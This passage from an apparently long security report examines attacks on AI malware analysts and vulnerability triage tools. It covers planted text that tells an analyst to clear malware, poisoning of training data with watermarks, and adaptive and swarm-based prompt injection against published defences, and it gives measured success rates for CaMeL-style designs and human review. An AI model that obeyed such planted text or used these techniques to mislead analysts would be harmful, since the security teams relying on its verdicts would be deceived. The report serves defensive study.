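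The same comment, word for word, turned up in nine other scripts over the next 15 months. The scripts came from at least four actors, and none was a variant of FRUITSHELL. The technique is evidently easy to copy, and people may well add the comment without knowing whether it works, because doing so takes almost no effort.

More skilled malware developers also use text to mislead AI analysts. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) mentions "template spraying", an advanced method designed to trick particular language models. The MANTLEMAZE family combines text for AI analysts with an attack that exploits flawed drivers (the software that connects hardware to the operating system) to disable security programs on the victim's machine, so its developers lose little if the text fails to fool an AI.

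In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman, who wrote the survey, applies it only to the best ones, so the average for all of them would presumably be lower. Success rates in the laboratory experiments on AI analysts ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and the wording. The 35% figure is therefore plausible, but it cannot be used to predict how a particular product would perform.

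A success rate of 35% would be high for text that takes a minute to add, though other detectors in the same product could still catch the malware.

#### Text that is readable but hard to recognise

Fetterman argues that this text must always be plain and is therefore always detectable. The first claim is roughly right, because the model has to be able to read the text, but a detector also has to identify the text's purpose, which is harder. Talos advises security teams to look for commands addressed to analysis systems. That would probably catch the commands in Skynet and FRUITSHELL. It could miss the status messages in macOS.Gaslight, which contain no commands, and the comment in GuardBreaker, which does not mention analysis.

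### Successes that nobody reports

The published cases are good evidence that malware authors are deliberately trying to mislead AI analysts. An author has no technical reason to put 38 fake system messages in a Mac backdoor, and UAC-0099 used its comment in a real attack. Skynet's author may only have been experimenting, but the other two cases show that groups with real targets consider AI analysts worth attacking.

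Published reports are much weaker evidence of how often these attacks succeed. A company may publish a report if its tool flags a file despite the planted text and a researcher then examines it. When the text works, the tool records the file as harmless and usually nobody looks at it again.

This can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose attackers send 100 malicious files with planted text, and the text fools an AI analyst into clearing 40 of them. If researchers later examine 54 of the 60 flagged files but only four of the 40 cleared ones, they will find four successes in 58 cases, a rate of 7% instead of the true 40%. The lack of a confirmed success in the three main cases is therefore weak evidence that AI analysts can resist such text.

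Collections probably also overrepresent crude attempts. A filter that searches for text addressed to an AI will find "ignore this file" much more easily than a believable note about an approved security test. The note in Friendly Fire contained no orders, so malware with a similar note might never match the filter. Samples used against only one or two victims may not reach VirusTotal at all.

The number of samples can also overstate the number of attacks, because many files in public collections were never used in one. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of AI-related malware, a wider category than malware designed to mislead AI analysts. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's product. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests or files that researchers had submitted. The count of 12 excludes attacks on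 computers without that product, but the gap is a good reason not to treat Talos's 84 samples as 84 attacks.

A security company could get better evidence by rechecking files that its AI analyst had cleared. If people examined a random sample of 300 and found no malware, probably less than 1% of all the cleared files would be malicious. Even such a small share could include many successful attacks at a company that scans millions of files, so it would also make sense to recheck every file that the AI cleared but another detector flagged.

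## Tests of defences against manipulation

An organisation can check the data that reaches its AI tools, make the models harder to fool, or limit the damage when a model makes a mistake. Most published tests concern language models, and these tests show that defences which stop known attacks often fail once an attacker adapts to them. The most dependable measures are therefore those that still work when the model does not recognise the attack.

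### Checking data before it counts

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it. A ranking tool that keeps one can give a KEV listing more weight than an anonymous post. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists provenance among the few signals that attackers cannot easily manipulate. However, provenance labels can be wrong. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that when a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system labels it as the user's own. They add that one design, FIDES, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

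Requiring agreement between independent sources makes it harder to get a false claim accepted. Suppose five sources score a flaw 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 out of 10. An attacker who controls two of them and sets both to 10 can raise the average from 3.2 to 6.2, but the median only from 3 to 4. As long as the attacker controls fewer than half the sources, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. The sources must be independent, however. Feedly and Vulnmon both listed the same malicious GitHub repositories, so a tool should count the separate origins of a claim, not the services that repeat it.

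Requiring a second source can delay true warnings, which also tend to start with one source. In VulnCheck's count, dozens of different sources were each the first to report attacks on one or more of the flaws, and waiting for a second source could have delayed many of those warnings. A better rule would let one source trigger a check but require more evidence before giving a flaw top priority.

A tool can also cap how much each source can change a score. A cap per account would achieve little, because attackers have used dozens of accounts to star their own repositories. A cap on all evidence from GitHub would be harder to get around, but it would also limit the score of a flaw whose real exploit was published there.

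The most direct way to check exploit code is to run it against the vulnerable program on an isolated machine. FORGE, which writes its own attacks, averaged $1.50 per CVE, so checking a few dozen claims should be affordable. Isolation is essential because some published exploits attack whoever runs them. A failed run does not prove that the code is fake, so such code should count as unconfirmed in a score.

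Poisoned training samples are hard to filter out because each one can look normal, as did the correctly labelled harmless programs in the watermark attack by Severi and colleagues. A developer could search for rare combinations of features that recur in many uploads. The attacker would then have to use a watermark that resembles ordinary software, which worked much less well in the Severi experiment. The filter would also discard some harmless files, such as programs built with the same unusual tool.

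Nobody seems to have tested caps or agreement rules on a working vulnerability score, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic.

### Training and certifying detectors

In adversarial training, a developer trains a detector on files altered to fool it. For each file x with correct label y, the developer searches the set T of possible changes for the one that causes the largest error, then adjusts the detector's parameters θ to reduce that error:

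Choose θ to minimise the average, over all training files, of max over t in T of L(f_θ(t(x)), y).

L measures how wrong the answer is. Each adjustment changes which alterations work best, so the developer has to repeat the search throughout training. This takes a lot of computation for malware, because every altered file must remain a working program.

A cheaper method is to train on a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *The Attacker Moves Second* because, in research on image classifiers, only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. A larger collection may not help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that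 a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

Certified robustness proves that a detector gives the same label to every version of a file, but only for that file and a defined set of alterations. One way to obtain this guarantee is to cut the file into blocks, have the detector label each block separately, and use the majority label for the file. Suppose the detector labels 70 of 100 blocks "malicious" and 30 "benign". Rewriting a block can change only that block's label, so an attacker who rewrites any 19 blocks leaves at least 51 labelled "malicious". The file therefore keeps its label under any attack that rewrites no more than 19 blocks, including attacks nobody has thought of.

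This certificate would not cover the method that fooled Cylance's product, which only added text to the end of a file. Adding 41 blocks that voted "benign" would bring the benign total to 71, outvoting the 70 blocks that voted "malicious". Monotone detectors resist additions but not removals.

Certification often reduces accuracy. For example, a detector that examines blocks separately misses the connections between them. A certificate also does not show that the original label was right. If a certified detector classifies a piece of malware as harmless, the certificate only guarantees that it will classify slightly altered copies as harmless too.

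### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences for language models. Ten address prompt injection, and two address users who try to misuse a model. The reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero, but those results came from tests with fixed or weak attacks.

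The researchers let the attacker respond to each defence. In their automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand. The table gives the main automated results for prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
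| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore embedded instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Search text for injections with a separate detector | Over 90% |
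| PIGuard | Searches text for injections with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The texts that succeeded often did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's action as a step that company policy required before the user's task, much as the note in Friendly Fire recommended a routine security check. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag a lot of ordinary business writing. The problem is probably worse in security work, because legitimate bug reports and logs often contain attack code.

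The test favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who plants text in another company's log normally has neither advantage, but can practise on a copy of a public detector or pay for access to the same commercial model. Defences can also fail against less well-equipped attackers. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

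Marking and detection can still stop crude attacks with few resources, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that purpose. In the log study, marking untrusted fields greatly reduced false "benign" labels but did little to prevent misleading summaries.

### How current models do

Developers have since trained their models against stronger attackers. OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red, which found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found them in 13%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of attempts succeeded when GPT-Red attacked the model directly as a user, compared with 3.77% when the malicious instructions were in material that the model read for someone else, as they would be in a log or bug report.

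Human attackers can also still manipulate AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the lowest published success rates for attacks from such competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest 15-attempt rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, with a 15-attempt rate of 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. A security team could therefore reduce its risk by giving an AI analyst direct access to the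 data it needs instead of having it operate a desktop.

However, these attacks were written for other models, so Fable 5.1 did not face an attacker who adapted to it. The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's later report, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%.

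#### A swarm of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026 by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a much harder test in which 16 AI agents in eight teams attacked a model. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attack texts so far, and had a combined limit of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target model used a tool that had nothing to do with its user's request. The table shows how often each target resisted when Gemini 4 Argon controlled the attacking agents.

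| Target model | Scenarios still unbroken after 150 attempts | Scenarios unbroken at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Fewer than 1% of the attacks from human competitions succeed against recent Gemini models, but the swarm succeeded in a third of the scenarios against the best of them. When weaker Gemini models controlled the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario, so a defence can have a perfect record only because its testers were not good enough.

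Attackers also gained a lot by learning from earlier successes. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm that started with no strategies and saved none failed to break 35% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it failed in only 5%. This is a risk when many companies use the same model, because a method that works at one company is likely to help at the next.

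The percentages probably overstate the danger to a complete product. Google switched off its additional protections, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure, which a model may be less likely to refuse. The study also included no models from Anthropic or OpenAI. But three of the four weakest models are open-weight, and a company might choose such models because it can run them on its own computers and keep its security data private.

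Additional protections help, though not always by much. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen, safeguards reduced the success of 200 attempts to manipulate it from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Why prompt injection may never go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the weakness may be permanent. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database treats that text only as data.

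David C argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking data, detecting attacks and training models are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that outsiders can trick into using its greater permissions on their behalf. He says developers should assume that this will sometimes happen and limit the damage. If they can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

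No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. This is progress, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the success rate is becoming too low to matter. If the true rate were 2%, a test of that size would still produce no successes about one time in 14. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

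Narisetty and colleagues agree that the model cannot provide a reliable boundary, but they are more hopeful about the software around it. SQL injection declined because developers changed the structure of queries, not because they got better at recognising malicious ones. Software around a language model could similarly determine which actions are allowed, whatever the model has read. David C also recommends this, and endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. Under this rule, an AI analyst reading a stranger's bug report could do only what the stranger could do.

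His argument shows that nobody can promise a model will resist every injection, but not that the rate of successful injections must stay high. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for sorting bug reports, where someone will probably correct a mistake later, but not for an agent that can run commands on every machine in a company.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models. Suppose a security team asks the system to rate new bug reports about the remote-access gateway and enter them in the team's tracker. A planning model receives this request but none of the reports, and writes a short program with a fixed series of steps. A quarantined model reads each report and returns a rating, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks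 which values came from untrusted text. It can also apply rules, such as one that forbids sending private code to an address found in a report.

If a report contains an instruction to email the gateway's source code to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no step for sending one. Even if the report completely manipulates the quarantined model, the model can only return a rating.

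According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and found no successful injections within the range of attacks they considered. With CaMeL, the system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one agent may include a stranger's text in its instructions to another agent, which then treats that text as trusted. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. They tested both designs with 949 planted attacks per model.

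| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chains of agents already exist in vulnerability management. FORGE is one, and text from a malicious web page could travel down it.

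The defences also lowered the agents' success rate on a separate set of industrial tasks. Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced it by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

Progent, another design, checks each tool call against a list of rules and can be added to an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds similar tools, but they acknowledge that a weak attack could explain the good result.

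#### The false label remains

These designs protect an AI analyst's actions, but the analyst can also do harm by giving a wrong assessment. If a planted note causes the quarantined model to rate a dangerous flaw as harmless, CaMeL still runs its program correctly and records the wrong rating. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from its scope.

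A wrong rating can also lead to a wrong action if the program contains a choice, such as "close the finding if the answer is benign, otherwise alert a person". The attacker can't add a step, but he can influence which of the existing steps the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it with misleading images such as fake buttons. An owner can reduce this risk by leaving steps like "close the finding" out of any program that depends on a stranger's text.

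Ordinary code can sometimes check a model's answer too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every arrangement that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter that searched each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works because it can be programmed in advance to recognise the secret. It can't check a triage verdict of "benign" this way, because a false verdict looks exactly like a true one, so triage needs other evidence.

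### What people can realistically check

Narrow permissions and isolation require relatively few resources and do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. An analyst that can only read files can't run an attacker's program, and a hostile exploit can steal little from a disposable machine that holds no passwords. But isolation is incomplete if the agent keeps even one outside connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a message that looks normal.

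People have to make the judgements that software can't, but they don't have time to check every finding. The annotators for VEX-Bench needed about half an hour to decide whether a flaw affected a project. At that speed, checking 1,000 findings would take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people, not counting the time to fix anything. Checking only the 100 findings at the top of the list would take 50 hours.

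Shared review of CVE records would be cheaper than having every company repeat the work. If half an hour per record were enough, about 30 people could check 100,000 records in a year, which a public agency could afford. Someone in each company would still have to decide which records matter there.

Reviewers also miss harmful items when nearly every item is harmless, as most testers did in the experiment Anthropic commissioned. Asking a person to approve every action therefore gives an impression of control but little protection. Reviewers' time is better spent on a few cases that software has selected, such as refusals, missing verdicts and patches that add a new way to run commands.

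Random audits of low-ranked findings are good at detecting widespread manipulation but poor at finding a single hidden flaw. If a team checks 50 of the 900 findings it has postponed, its chance of finding one particular flaw is 5.6%. If an attacker has hidden 30 flaws, the chance of finding at least one is over 80%, and that discovery should prompt a wider search. A targeted audit can do better when the tool keeps provenance records. If outsiders' text lowered the priority of only 40 of the 900, checking those 40 would take about 20 hours and cover every flaw hidden that way.

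Reversible patches limit the damage when false alarms lead to hurried, unnecessary changes. A team can install a patch on a few machines first and keep the old version ready in case something breaks. This doesn't help much against a hidden flaw in an AI-written patch, because nothing visibly breaks, and restoring the old version also restores the original flaw. Gradual installation also takes time, which is scarce under a three-day deadline.

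### The 1,000 findings again

In the earlier example, the team could fix 100 of its 1,000 findings, and the ten dangerous flaws were spread evenly over the first 100 places. Adding 30 false alarms pushed three of those flaws out of the first 100, so the team fixed only seven. At FORGE's average price, testing the exploit code behind all 30 false alarms would cost $45. If the tests kept 25 of them off the list, the other five would displace half a dangerous flaw on average, instead of three.

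Protecting against suppression can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop. Suppose the team decides that text from outsiders may never lower a finding's priority. If honest comments would have removed 20 harmless findings from the top 100, those findings now stay and push out two dangerous flaws, which is worse than an attack that hides one. It makes more sense to have a person check the 20 comments, which takes about ten hours.

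| Attack on the list | Most useful defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fake exploits push harmless findings to the top | Run the code in isolation before counting it | Working exploits for trivial flaws |
| Many false posts raise a score | Cap each type of source; count independent origins | False claims across several types of source |
| A planted comment makes a dangerous flaw look harmless | Have a person check findings that outsiders' text has lowered | A convincing lie that also fools the person |
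| An altered function gets past a trained detector | Adversarial training; certificates for defined changes | Changes outside the training or certificate |
| Poisoned samples teach a detector to treat a watermark as a sign of harmless software | Search for repeated rare features; keep a set of checked files | Watermarks that resemble ordinary software |
| A bug report tells an agent to leak code | Narrow permissions; CaMeL or a similar design | A false rating or summary |
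| A bug report asks for a patch with a hidden flaw | Human review of any behaviour the repair does not need | A subtle flaw in code that looks necessary |
| Planted text makes the model refuse or stop | Send missing verdicts to a person | Delay, if the attacker sends many such files |

None of these measures would catch an attacker who plants nothing and uses a private exploit so rarely that the flaw's score stays low. The team's best protection against such an attacker is to patch exposed machines early, even when the predicted risk is small, but this uses up some of its 100 fixes.
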